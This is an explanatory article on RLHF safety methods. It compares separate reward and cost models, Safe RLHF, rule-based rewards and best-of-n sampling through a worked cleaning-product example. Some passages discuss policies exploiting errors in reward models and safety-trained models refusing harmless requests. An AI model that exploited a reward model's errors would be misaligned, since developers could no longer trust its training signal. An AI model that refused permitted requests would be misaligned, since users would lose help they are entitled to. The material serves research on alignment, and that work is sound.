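# Separate reward models and safety trained into the policy in reinforcement learning from human feedback

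## How RLHF uses a reward model and a policy

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method for training AI systems on people's judgements of which outputs are better. Developers use it to turn language models, which by themselves only continue a text, into assistants that answer questions and decline some requests. The method uses two models, a policy and a reward model. The policy writes the answers. The reward model takes a question and an answer and returns a number that estimates how well people would like that answer. Training then adjusts the policy until its answers score well.

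A developer who wants a safe assistant can therefore keep the judgement about what is safe in a separate model that scores answers, or train it into the policy, which then behaves safely with nothing checking it. Researchers disagree about which arrangement is safer. The disagreement is harder to follow because the two arrangements overlap, since a trained policy learned most of its safe behaviour from a reward model's scores during training.

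### The policy

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The software picks one, appends it to the text and repeats until it picks a token that ends the response. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so for any prompt the model defines a probability distribution over all possible responses.

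The term "policy" comes from reinforcement learning, where it means a rule that maps a situation to probabilities over actions. In RLHF, the situation is the prompt and the action is the complete response. This makes RLHF an unusually simple kind of reinforcement learning. A robot's action changes the world and leads to further actions, but in RLHF each prompt gets one response and one score, and the next prompt comes from a list.

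One example will serve throughout. A user asks which cleaning products are dangerous to mix. A real policy could produce an astronomical number of different answers, but suppose there are only three:

- R, a refusal to discuss the subject;
- S, a safe explanation, which names the combinations to avoid and what to do after an accident;
- H, a harmful answer, which covers the same ground in more detail and adds instructions for producing a toxic gas on purpose.

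Before RLHF the policy gives these answers with probabilities 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3.

### From comparisons to a reward model

Learning a reward from comparisons became practical before there were chatbots. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) wanted to train simulated robots and Atari players on goals that are hard to write as a formula, such as doing a backflip. Having a person score every attempt would have taken too long, so they asked people to compare pairs of clips one or two seconds long, fitted a reward model to the comparisons, and used the model to score everything else. People gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions, and teaching the backflip took about an hour of human time.

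Five years later, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) applied the method to OpenAI's GPT-3 to produce InstructGPT. Its three-step procedure became standard.

The first step is supervised fine-tuning. About 40 contractors wrote examples of good answers, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them on about 13,000 prompts. The resulting model can already hold a conversation. It also serves as the reference policy, the fixed model used in later training to measure how far the policy has moved. The probabilities 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 in the example belong to a reference policy.

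In the second step, the contractors ranked between four and nine of the model's responses to each of about 33,000 prompts. A ranking of nine responses gives 36 pairs to compare. To build the reward model, the researchers took a fine-tuned language model and replaced its final layer, which produces token probabilities, with one that returns a single number. InstructGPT's reward model had 6 billion parameters even when the policy had 175 billion, partly to save computation and partly because training the larger reward model could be unstable.

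Comparisons say which of two answers is better, while a reward model has to return a score for one answer at a time. The bridge between them is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for deriving scores from pairwise contests. It assumes that each response y to a prompt x has a hidden score r(x, y), and that the chance of a rater preferring one response to another depends only on the difference:

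P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The function σ turns any difference into a number between 0 and 1. Christiano and colleagues compare it to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other. Suppose raters judge the three cleaning answers on helpfulness alone, and the hidden scores are 0 for R, 2 for S and 3 for H. Raters then prefer S to R with probability σ(2 − 0), which is 88%, and H to S with probability σ(3 − 2), which is 73%.

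Nobody observes the hidden scores, so training has to recover them from the choices. For each pair, with y_w the response that the rater chose and y_l the one the rater rejected, the loss is

loss = −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)).

The loss is small when the reward model scores the chosen response well above the rejected one, and large when it has the order wrong. If raters choose H over S in 73% of many comparisons, a reward model that scores the two equally has an average loss of 0.69. Scoring H one point higher lowers the average to 0.58, which is the minimum. At two points it rises to 0.66, because the model is now overconfident and has a large loss on the 27% of comparisons in which the rater chose S. The gap between the scores therefore depends on how often raters prefer one response to the other.

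The predictions depend only on the differences between scores, so adding ten to every score would change none of them. The 0 for R is therefore a convention. Ouyang and colleagues likewise shifted their scores so that the contractors' demonstrations averaged zero.

*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026), a survey of preference learning, points out that people violate the assumptions behind this model of human judgement. Preferences can be circular, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, and a single score cannot represent raters who want different things. InstructGPT's raters agreed with one another about 73% of the time. (This figure is unrelated to the 73% above. Two raters drawn at random from a 73–27 split agree only 61% of the time, so H against S is more contested than InstructGPT's average pair.) When Ouyang and colleagues trained reward models on some raters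 and tested them on others, the models predicted the new raters' choices 69.6% of the time, against 72.4% for the raters they had learned from. Reward models of that period were therefore imprecise even on ordinary answers, partly because the raters themselves disagreed.

### Training the policy against the score

In the third step, the reward model replaces the raters. The policy answers a prompt, the reward model scores the answer, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Ouyang and colleagues used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which keeps each adjustment small, and ran it on another 31,000 prompts that needed no human labels.

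Maximising the score alone would be a mistake. The reward model has learned from answers that resemble the reference policy's, and its scores for very different text may mean little. The standard objective therefore subtracts a penalty for straying:

maximise: expected reward − β × KL(policy ‖ reference policy).

KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. Here it is the logarithm of the ratio of a response's new probability to its reference probability, averaged over the responses that the new policy gives. It is zero when the policy has not changed. The developer chooses the number β, which sets how strongly training penalizes divergence from the reference.

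This problem has an exact solution, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, set out along with its derivation:

new probability of y = reference probability of y × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

Each response's new probability is its reference probability multiplied by exp(reward/β), then divided by Z(x), the sum of these products over all responses, so that the probabilities add up to one. With β = 1, the cleaning example gives the following results.

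| Response | Reference probability | Reward | exp(reward) | Product | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R (refusal) | 0.20 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| S (safe explanation) | 0.50 | 2 | 7.39 | 3.69 | 0.37 |
| H (harmful answer) | 0.30 | 3 | 20.09 | 6.03 | 0.61 |

The products add up to 9.92, which is Z. Training has doubled the probability of the harmful answer, from 0.30 to about 0.61, and reduced the probability of the refusal to almost zero.

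The probability of H stops at 0.61 rather than rising to 1 because each response's reward, minus its own share of the penalty, is now the same. For H this is 3 − log(0.61/0.30), or about 2.29, and S and R give the same value. Shifting probability from one response to another therefore no longer gains anything. A policy that always answered H would get the full reward of 3 but incur a penalty of 1.20, leaving 1.80, which is less than the 1.90 the unchanged reference policy gets.

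Nobody can compute Z for a real language model, because it is a sum over every possible text, so PPO approaches the solution by trial and error. The formula still describes the policy that training moves toward and shows the effect of β. At β = 0.5, the harmful answer's probability reaches 0.81. With no penalty, the optimum puts all its probability on the top-scoring response and no longer reflects the preference of the 27% of raters who chose S. Raheja and Pochhi call this preference collapse.

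A high β can keep a lower-reward answer ahead. At β = 2, S has a probability of 0.47 and H has 0.46, although S has the lower reward. In *Alignment-Aware Decoding*, Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2025) derive the general condition that the lower-scoring answer remains likelier whenever the reference policy favoured it strongly enough to outweigh the reward gap divided by β. They regard this as a defect, since the trained policy inherits the biases of the model it started from. Here the inherited bias helps slightly, because the reward is wrong. But H has the highest reward, so training raises its probability above 0.30 at every value of β, and a penalty for moving away from the reference policy cannot remove a fault that policy already has.

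In this example, the raters answered the question they were given, the reward model learned their answers perfectly, and the optimisation found the true optimum. The harm came from the decision to ask only about helpfulness. Ouyang and colleagues made a similar decision. When a request was potentially harmful, they had their labellers prioritise helpfulness to the user in the training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluation, "since this is what we really care about". They wrote that doing otherwise in training would have required difficult design decisions, which they left to future work. One later approach was to add a cost model, a second reward model that scores only harm.

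InstructGPT's makers measured its success by how often labellers preferred its answers. Labellers preferred the largest version's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time, and they preferred even the version with 1.3 billion parameters to GPT-3 with 175 billion. When asked to be respectful, the InstructGPT models produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3, but they showed no significant improvement on two tests of social bias.

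### How the recipe has grown

The three steps are still recognisable in current practice, but developers now combine them with other training methods. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025; latest version November 2026) treats RLHF as one component of "post-training", which covers everything after a model's initial training on raw text. Another component is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program, rather than a learned model of human preferences, checks a mathematical answer or a piece of code. The Chinese reasoning model DeepSeek R1 had a long phase of this training, then a final phase that combined verifiable rewards with reward models trained on preferences. For several 2026 models, including Kimi K3 with nine specialists and DeepSeek V4 with more than ten, developers first trained separate experts in different skills and then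 taught a single model to reproduce what each of them does.

The scorers have become more varied too. Developers often prompt an ordinary language model to act as the judge, and *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes the use of rubrics, which list explicit criteria for the judge to assess one by one, with the results combined into a score. "Grader" is a convenient word for anything that scores a response, whether a reward model, a prompted language model, a rule or a test. In safety, learned and prompted graders matter most, because a program can't check whether an explanation of cleaning products gives too much detail the way it can check a sum.

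### Two questions that the debate merges

In the basic recipe, users receive the policy without the reward model once reinforcement learning has finished. The web edition of Lambert's textbook, the RLHF Book, describes the model that comes out of this stage as often the final one users get. So a phrase such as "safety through a reward model" can mean either a system like InstructGPT, which used a reward model only to shape the policy during training, or a system that still uses a reward model to check answers before anyone reads them.

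Whether the policy was trained with a separate reward model is a different question from whether the system still uses any grader when it answers a user.

Researchers usually classify methods by the second question alone. Berdoz and colleagues divide the field into training-time methods, which change a model's weights to internalise the desired behaviour, and inference-time methods, which steer the output without changing the weights. The survey *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) applies the same division to reward models, which developers can use to update the policy or to guide its choice of text as it writes. This division is sound, but it puts RLHF in the same class as direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method of Rafailov and colleagues. The two differ on the first question, because DPO trains the policy directly on the preference pairs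 and never fits a separate reward model.

Best-of-n sampling instead applies the reward model at inference time. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) defines it as drawing n responses from a reference model and returning the one that a learned reward model scores highest. The reference model's weights never change, and the reward model has to run for every answer.

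*WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) showed early on that a reward model can improve a system's answers without being used to train the policy. The researchers trained a version of GPT-3 to answer questions with the help of a web browser, and built a reward model from human comparisons of its answers. They used the reward model as the target for reinforcement learning, as the judge in best-of-n sampling, and in both ways together. Compared with the same model given only supervised training, people preferred the reinforcement-learned version 58% of the time and the best-of-64 version 68% of the time. The version the researchers judged best used no reinforcement learning. Its policy was trained only to imitate human demonstrations, and the reward model was used only to choose among the answers it sampled.

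The remaining combination uses a grader at deployment but no separate reward model. The method of Berdoz and colleagues scores tokens using the policy itself. It runs a policy trained with DPO alongside its own reference policy. At each step, the system compares the probabilities that the two give to the plausible next tokens and picks the token whose probability the training raised most.

| | No grader consulted at deployment | A grader consulted at deployment |
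|---|---|---|
| Separate reward model used to train the policy | Ordinary RLHF | Best-of-n sampling from an RLHF-trained policy |
| No separate reward model used to train the policy | DPO; supervised fine-tuning alone | Best-of-n sampling from a supervised policy; alignment-aware decoding |

Much of the confusion in the debate comes from using evidence about one column of this table to draw conclusions about the other. An experiment that finds RLHF better or worse than DPO compares two systems in the left-hand column. In both, the policy answers without a grader checking its output, so the result is evidence about how to train a policy, not about whether to keep a grader in use after training. An experiment that adds a filter to a finished model tests whether such checks help, but not how to train the policy.

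A system's place in the table also doesn't determine whether it is safe. After ordinary RLHF with β = 1, the policy in the cleaning example gives the harmful answer 61% of the time, and nothing blocks that answer. Adding best-of-n sampling with the same reward model would make this worse, because the system would return the harmful answer whenever it appeared among the samples. A grader at deployment helps here only if it scores something that the training reward left out.

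## The case for judging safety with a separate reward model

Adding a cost model is an obvious fix for the cleaning example, where the reward scored only helpfulness. The argument for putting the developer's judgement into a separate model covers more than this fault and predates its use in chatbots. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) sets it out as a research programme at the AI company DeepMind, at a time when the agents mostly played video games.

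### Learning what to do apart from how to do it

Leike and colleagues split the problem of making an agent do what its user intends into two parts. A reward model learns from the user's feedback what the user wants, and the agent then learns how to achieve it through reinforcement learning.

The split depends on two assumptions. The first is that a model can learn people's intentions accurately enough from examples, as models have learned other fuzzy concepts, such as what separates cats from dogs in images. The second is that judging an outcome is usually easier than producing it. Leike and colleagues compare this to finding a round trip through a network that visits every point exactly once, which can take exponentially long, even though a proposed trip is quick to check. They concede that the second assumption fails for yes-or-no questions, where judging an answer takes as much knowledge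 as giving it, but say it holds again if the answer must include an explanation. For safety it probably holds unevenly, because most people can recognise an insult, but only a chemist can tell whether a chemistry answer includes the step that makes it dangerous.

If both assumptions hold, keeping the judge separate gives a developer three advantages, which the modern case for separate safety judges takes as premises. The developer can test the judge before training any policy against it. They can also revise it when the rules change, and in later designs they can do so without collecting new human labels. Finally, they can measure helpfulness and harm separately and decide how to trade them off, whereas raters who give a single overall preference each make that choice themselves.

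Leike and colleagues favor a separate reward model mainly because it can be tested apart from the policy. If an agent misbehaves, its developers can find out whether the reward model was wrong or the policy failed to learn from a correct one. The researchers reproduce an earlier comparison between learned rewards and the true game score in nine Atari games. The two agreed well in Beamrider, Hero and Q\*bert, and poorly in Private Eye, Breakout and Montezuma's Revenge. The plots show in which games the agent is pursuing the wrong objective, without anyone having to watch it play.

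They also acknowledge that a good reward model doesn't guarantee good behaviour. A policy may fail to learn the right behaviour from a correct reward, for example because it never tried that behaviour during training. It may also find and exploit the reward model's errors, which they call "possibly the greatest weakness of reward modeling".

The three designs below use the judge only during training, so they belong with ordinary RLHF in the top left cell of the table above. They differ from InstructGPT in what the reward measures.

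### Safe RLHF and the cost model

In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) had crowdworkers first label each response as safe or harmful, with "safe" meaning that it posed no risk in any of 14 categories such as hate speech, financial crime and self-harm. The crowdworkers then ranked the responses to each prompt twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. A rater comparing the cleaning answers could rank H first for helpfulness and last for harmlessness without having to decide which matters more.

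The researchers trained a reward model on the helpfulness rankings, with the pairwise loss described earlier. They trained a cost model on the harm labels, with a loss that has two extra terms:

loss = −log σ(c(x, y_h) − c(x, y_s)) − log σ(s_h · c(x, y_h)) − log σ(s_s · c(x, y_s)).

Here c is the cost, y_h is the more harmful response of the pair and y_s is the safer one. Each s is +1 if the rater marked that response as harmful and −1 if safe. The first term ranks the two responses, as a reward model's loss does. The other terms push the costs of harmful responses above zero and the costs of safe ones below it.

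A cost of zero marks the boundary between safe and harmful responses, whereas a reward of zero is a convention. A developer needs this fixed zero to set a meaningful limit on cost. For a response with cost c, σ(c) estimates the chance that a rater would call it harmful. Suppose the cleaning answers have costs of −1 for R, −1 for S and +2 for H. The cost model gives H an 88% chance of being harmful and the other two 27% each.

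Training then maximises the average reward, subject to the limit that the average cost stays at or below zero. To enforce the limit, Dai and colleagues use a Lagrange multiplier, a standard device in optimisation that turns a limit into a price. The policy trains on the combined score

r(x, y) − λ × c(x, y),

where λ is the price of one unit of harm. The training program keeps a running average of the cost. When the average is over the limit, the program raises λ, and when the average is under the limit, it lowers λ so that the policy doesn't give up helpfulness for safety it already has.

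With λ = 1, the combined scores in the cleaning example are 1 for R, 3 for S and 1 for H. Putting these into the formula for the optimal policy, again with β = 1, gives products of 0.54, 10.04 and 0.82, which add up to 11.40. The harmful answer's probability falls from 0.61 to about 0.07, and the safe explanation takes most of the difference. (Dai and colleagues also rescale the combined score as λ changes, which this calculation leaves out.)

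| Response | Reward | Cost | Probability, λ = 0 | Probability, λ ≈ 0.38 | Probability, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R (refusal) | 0 | −1 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| S (safe explanation) | 2 | −1 | 0.37 | 0.63 | 0.88 |
| H (harmful answer) | 3 | +2 | 0.61 | 0.33 | 0.07 |
| Average cost | | | 0.82 | 0.00 | −0.79 |

Dai and colleagues applied the method to Alpaca-7B, a small open model, in three successive rounds. In each round they collected responses from the current policy, had crowdworkers label them, trained new reward and cost models, and trained the policy again. From the second round on, they also attacked the policy themselves to find prompts that still drew harmful answers, and added those prompts to the data. By the crowdworkers' labels, the share of harmful answers on the test prompts fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. On an Elo scale fitted to human comparisons, the final policy gained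 364 points for helpfulness and 238 for harmlessness.

That drop doesn't show how much the separation contributed, because new data and deliberate attacks would help most methods. A control from the first round is better evidence. Dai and colleagues had crowdworkers label the same responses with a single overall preference, then ran ordinary RLHF on those labels. Helpfulness improved notably, but harmlessness improved much less than under Safe RLHF.

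They also tried seven fixed weights on cost, from 0.01 to 100, and none did as well as the adjustable λ. This result is harder to interpret, because in the cleaning example a fixed weight of 0.38 produces exactly the same policy as a λ that settles at 0.38. The advantage of adjusting λ may therefore be mostly practical, since nobody knows the right weight beforehand and seven guesses over such a wide range can easily miss it.

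Ji, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *PKU-SafeRLHF*, repeated the comparison on a larger dataset from the same university, with both kinds of label on the same answers. They fine-tuned three versions of Alpaca and measured how often each fine-tuned model beat the model it started from on harmlessness. Models trained with separate labels won 94.0% of the time on one version, against 88.6% for single labels, and 92.5% against 86.8% on another. On the oldest version the rates were nearly equal, at 86.5% and 86.1%. The models with separate labels also used the Safe RLHF algorithm while the others used ordinary RLHF, so the effect of the labels can't be separated from the effect of the algorithm.

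In the same work, Ji and colleagues tested the cost model on its own by having people grade how safe various answers were and comparing the grades with the model's scores. The scores rose and fell with the grades, and a cost of zero lay between grades 3 and 4, where the human scale divides unsafe from safe. A developer can run this check before any reinforcement learning.

### What a limit on average cost allows

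Dai and colleagues first wrote their objective so that no response to any prompt could have a cost above zero. They replaced this with a limit on the average cost because they saw no straightforward way to enforce the stricter version with reinforcement learning.

In the cleaning example, the replacement loses a great deal. Each harmful answer adds 2 to the total cost and each safe one subtracts 1, so the average is zero when the policy gives H exactly one third of the time. The smallest λ that achieves this is about 0.38, and training stops there because raising λ further would only reduce reward. The resulting policy satisfies the limit but still explains how to make a toxic gas in one conversation out of three. The reference policy did so only 30% of the time. Its average cost was −0.1, so it was already within the limit, and training made it slightly more dangerous.

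A more confident cost model can make matters worse. Suppose a new model gives the two safe answers a cost of −4 instead of −1, and still gives H a cost of +2. The policy trained with no penalty, which gives H 61% of the time, now has an average cost of about −0.36 and passes, even though nothing about the harmful answer has changed.

Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, named this problem "safety compensation" and pointed out that it also happens across prompts, since a cost of −10 on one question can offset a cost of +5 on another. They found that a Safe RLHF version of Alpaca-7B had an average cost of −12.50, far inside the limit, yet 9.4% of its answers had costs above zero. They also took a model that already met the average limit even though nearly half its answers were unsafe, and found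 that training it further under the same limit did not make it any safer.

The simplest reply is to set a stricter limit. Dai and colleagues allowed for this, and lowered theirs from 0 to −3 for the second and third rounds. In the cleaning example, a limit of −0.5 reduces how often the model gives the harmful answer to one time in six, and a limit of −0.9 reduces it to one in thirty. But how strict a limit is depends on the lowest possible average cost, which here is −1. Developers don't know that minimum for a real cost model, and it changes whenever they retrain the cost model, so they have to find a suitable limit by trial and error.

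Peng and colleagues prevent this compensation by counting only positive costs. Safe answers then have a cost of zero however safe they are, so the average cost is zero only if the policy never gives a harmful answer. Their λ never falls, and it rises, up to a cap, as long as harmful answers appear in training. With λ = 3, this rule would leave H with a probability of 0.4% in the cleaning example.

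On Alpaca-7B, the change raised the share of safe answers from 90.58% to 96.08%. Average helpfulness ended above its starting level, whereas with Safe RLHF it had ended below. The safety percentages come from the same cost model that supplied the training signal. GPT-4, judging answers to mostly different prompts, rated 72.03% safe for the new method and 51.16% for Safe RLHF. Its ratings confirm that the new method is safer, but they give much less reason than the cost model's to think that either policy is safe.

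Other researchers set limits on the worst outcomes. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a measure for RLHF called *conditional value at risk*, which is the average over only the worst fraction of responses. If the limit of zero applied to the worst tenth of the cleaning answers, the policy could give H at most one time in thirty instead of one in three.

*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (2026) proposes a limit on the whole distribution of costs. For any level of cost, the trained policy must be no more likely than a reference policy to exceed it. With the original model as the reference, this rule would hold H at 0.30 and would have prevented the small deterioration described above, but it provides little protection when the reference policy is itself unsafe.

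*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) addresses a different gap. Developers estimate the average cost from a sample, and the estimate may be wrong, so the method adds a statistical guarantee that the trained policy meets its limit. Because the limit is still on expected cost, a policy could meet it with near certainty while giving the harmful answer a third of the time.

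A policy may also be unable to meet a limit on the tail. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (2026) finds that, for simulated robots, controlling the worst tenth of episodes worked in four locomotion tasks but failed in four navigation tasks. In navigation, the safe episodes either achieved little or happened too rarely. The paper did not test language models, but the obstacle is probably general. In the cleaning example, a heavy penalty on H works well because the policy already gives the safe explanation half the time. If the policy could only refuse or give the harmful answer, the same penalty would lead it to refuse.

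Leike and colleagues anticipated part of this in 2018. They suggested that blocking an unacceptable action can work better than penalizing it heavily, since a large enough reward elsewhere can outweigh any penalty.

### Rules in place of labels

Safe RLHF needs new labels whenever the developer changes its definition of harm, and labellers don't always apply the definition they are given. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues at OpenAI, 2024) reports that some labellers preferred answers about self-harm that recommended a US suicide hotline, which is no use to someone in another country. The paper instead proposes writing the rules down and having a language model check whether answers follow them.

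The method works in four steps.

1. Developers decide which kind of response each type of request should get: a plain refusal, a sympathetic refusal (for someone who mentions wanting to hurt themselves, for instance) or an answer.
2. They break the desired behaviour into propositions that are either true or false of a response, such as "contains a short apology", "refuses", or "criticises the user". A prompted language model estimates the probability that each one is true.
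3. A small formula multiplies each probability by a weight and adds the results to the score from a reward model trained only on helpfulness: total reward = helpfulness reward + Σ wᵢ × φᵢ, where φᵢ is the probability of proposition i (or of a combination of propositions) and wᵢ is its weight.
4. To set the weights, a language model writes four responses to each of about 6,700 prompts, including an ideal one, some flawed ones and, where the prompt calls for a refusal, one with forbidden content. The rules determine their correct order, and a fitting program adjusts the weights until the total reward reproduces it.

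With around twenty features per type of response, the last step takes a couple of minutes on a laptop. The researchers labelled 518 responses themselves and used those labels to refine the grader's prompts. The rule-based part uses no other human labels.

The cleaning question is harmless, so the policy should answer it. Suppose the fitted weights are −2 for refusing and −4 for forbidden content. The total rewards are then −2 for R, 2 for S and −1 for H, and the optimal policy gives the safe explanation 96% of the time. The rules penalise the needless refusal directly, whereas the cost model scored R and S the same.

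Mu and colleagues compared policies trained in three ways, using human evaluators who didn't know which policy had written each answer. F1 here is the harmonic mean of the other two columns, so it is high only when both are.

| Reward used in training | Answers free of forbidden content | Harmless requests not refused | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| Helpfulness plus human safety labels | 100.0% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
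| Helpfulness plus rules | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

The rules reduced over-refusal from about 15% to 3%, a large practical gain. But the policy trained on human labels was safer. On 790 unsafe prompts from real chatbot conversations, Meta's safety classifier Llama Guard 2 flagged 1.2% of its answers and 4.8% of the rule-trained policy's. F1 counts a needless refusal and a harmful answer as equally bad, so even the policy with no safety training scores higher on it than the human-label baseline. A developer who considers one harmful answer worse than several needless refusals could reasonably prefer the human labels on this evidence.

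The first version of the human-label baseline refused every harmless request in the evaluation. Labellers had rated refusals of dangerous prompts highly, as instructed, but had seen few refusals of harmless prompts to rate poorly. This imbalance caused the refusals even though safety data made up only 1% of the reward model's training set. The researchers discovered the problem after a full run of reinforcement learning and repaired the data by adding refusals as bad examples.

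This supports the claim that a developer can test a judge separately, although the researchers didn't think to do so before training the policy. When they looked at the faulty reward model's scores, they saw that it scored refusals of harmless requests almost as high as helpful answers. They could have seen this before training. Mu and colleagues did run such a check on the helpfulness-only reward model, and found that on requests the policy should refuse, it couldn't tell perfect refusals from forbidden content.

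There is also evidence that developers can revise a reward model without new labels. Adding the rule-based score to the over-cautious human-trained reward model cut over-refusals by 16%. Developers still have to run reinforcement learning on the policy again before users notice any difference, so this saves labelling but not training.

### A reward model that reads the rules

Under the OpenAI method, someone has to write new propositions, tune the prompts and refit the weights for each new set of rules. A company that serves a children's publisher, a film studio and a public prosecutor would have to do this for each client. In *Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment*, Jiang, Khodabande and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model that takes the written rules as part of its input.

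Jiang and colleagues argue that existing safety filters that read written rules make poor rewards. A filter classifies responses as safe or unsafe, so its probabilities tend to sit close to 0 or 1. A slightly improper answer and an appalling one then get nearly the same score, which gives reinforcement learning no useful signal about which changes are improvements. Their Configurable Safety Reward Model instead returns a graded score, based on how much probability it gives to the word "safe" compared with "unsafe" after reading the rules, the conversation and the response.

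To make the score depend on the rules, the researchers trained the model on the same responses under many different rules, which required no new human labels. Some examples add a category that forbids the response, or remove the one that forbade it. Others pair a strict and a lenient wording of one rule, and the model learns to order the two by strictness. A language model wrote these wordings, and the researchers kept a pair only if a statistical test showed that the strict version caught nearly everything the lenient one did.

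On CoSApien, a benchmark of custom safety policies, the model scored an F1 of 94.6%, against 86.9% for the best alternative. On the harder DynaBench, it scored 75.8%, only slightly above the 73.4% that its starting model, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, scored without this training.

Jiang and colleagues also tested what happens when someone edits the rules, which matters most for the claim that written rules are easy to revise. Among responses that broke a single rule, the model flagged 84% as unsafe with the rule in place and about 72% with it deleted. The figure fell to about 14% only when they replaced the rule with an explicit permission. The model has evidently kept general notions of harm from its training, so a developer who wants to allow something has to permit it explicitly in the rules.

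Finally, they used the model as the reward for training a small open model, Mistral 7B, under five different sets of rules. With one reinforcement learning algorithm, the new reward model gave the best combination of safety and helpfulness on all five. The gain came from helpfulness, and training with the unmodified Llama model as the reward produced a safer model every time. Under an Arab publisher's rules, the new reward model led to scores of 0.77 for safety and 4.75 for helpfulness, compared with 0.92 and 3.80 for unmodified Llama. Jiang and colleagues regard the safer model as over-cautious, and they may well be right. Still, the OpenAI rules involved the same trade-off when compared with human labels, and in both cases the main score favours the model that refuses less. The researchers did not study whether models learn to exploit the new reward model over longer training.

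### Disagreement among raters and errors in the judge

All these designs need some standard of harm, and people disagree about it. Asking raters about helpfulness and safety separately helps a little. Crowdworkers in Dai and colleagues' study agreed with one another 69.0% of the time on helpfulness and 66.5% on safety, compared with 61.7% when they had to give one overall preference. In about a third of cases, they still disagreed about which answer was safer.

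Like any reward model, a cost model reduces that disagreement to a single number. If half the raters call a response harmful and half call it harmless, the best-fitting cost is near zero. A response that every rater finds slightly doubtful also ends up near zero. The two cases may call for different treatment, especially if the raters who object come from the group that the response would hurt, but they get nearly the same score. Ji and colleagues report inconsistent labels among their 28 annotators and warn that sensitivity to harmful content differs between regions.

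Written rules move the disagreement to the people who write them. Mu and colleagues assume that the relevant parties have already deliberated and agreed on a policy, and Leike and colleagues had likewise left aside the question of whose preferences an agent should follow. But a separate judge makes the decision visible. Someone who disagrees with a rule about self-harm can read it and object to it, which is much harder with a hundred thousand comparisons.

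The judge can also misapply a good rule. The accuracy of OpenAI's proposition grader rose from 44% for the smallest model to 94% for the largest, and the smaller graders produced policies that refused more harmless requests. The system also has to recognise the type of request. Human labellers agreed on only 85% of the prompts that the automatic labeller marked as ones to answer. If the labeller is wrong, the system will apply rules meant for another type of request and reward the wrong behaviour.

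Cost models have similar trouble. In Dai and colleagues' first round, the cost model correctly classified 95.6% of test responses as safe or harmful. In the next two rounds, when the data included prompts from deliberate attacks, accuracy was about 85%. A single model's mistakes are also more dangerous than the same number of mistakes spread across many raters, because the model is likely to repeat them on every similar response, where optimisation can find and exploit them.

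A policy that has learned such a mistake still has it in deployment, where none of these designs includes a separate model to catch it. Dai and colleagues themselves recommend adding checks before and after the model's answer. Developers can also keep using a cost model while the policy writes. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) applies the trade-off between reward and cost at that stage, without changing the policy's weights.

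## Steering a finished model's answers with a reward model

A developer who keeps a reward or cost model running after training can use it to steer every answer without changing the policy's weights. This separates that model from the policy more completely than Safe RLHF does, because a corrected reward or cost model changes the system's behaviour as soon as the developer installs it. Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation*, add that one reward model can guide many different policies and can be much smaller than any of them. However, steering this way takes extra computation on every answer.

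### Choosing among complete answers

Best-of-n sampling is the simplest method, and its effect on safety depends on what the grader scores. Suppose a safety grader always scores a safe cleaning answer above a harmful one. The system then returns the harmful answer only if all n samples are harmful, so at n = 4 its probability falls from 0.3 to 0.3⁴, or about 0.008. With a reward model that scores only helpfulness, that probability rises to 0.76.

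Even the perfect safety grader scores the refusal and the safe explanation equally, so refusals rise from 20% to 28% of answers as the harmful ones disappear. Scoring by reward minus λ times cost, as in Safe RLHF, avoids this. With λ = 2, the refusal scores 2, the safe explanation 4 and the harmful answer −1, so the system returns the safe explanation 94% of the time at n = 4.

Selection changes the distribution of answers just as training does, and a standard formula limits how far:

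KL(best-of-n ‖ reference policy) ≤ ln n − (n − 1)/n.

To derive the formula, let u be the share of the policy's answers that score lower than a given answer. The system returns that answer if one of the n draws produces it and the other n − 1 all score lower, so selection multiplies its probability by about n × u^(n−1). Averaging the logarithm of this factor over the answers the system returns gives the formula.

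| n | Limit on KL | Highest possible win rate against one sample | Harmful answer, perfect safety grader | Harmful answer, helpfulness only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 80% | 0.8% | 76% |
| 16 | 1.84 | 94% | 4 in a billion | 99.7% |
| 64 | 3.17 | 98% | effectively zero | effectively 100% |

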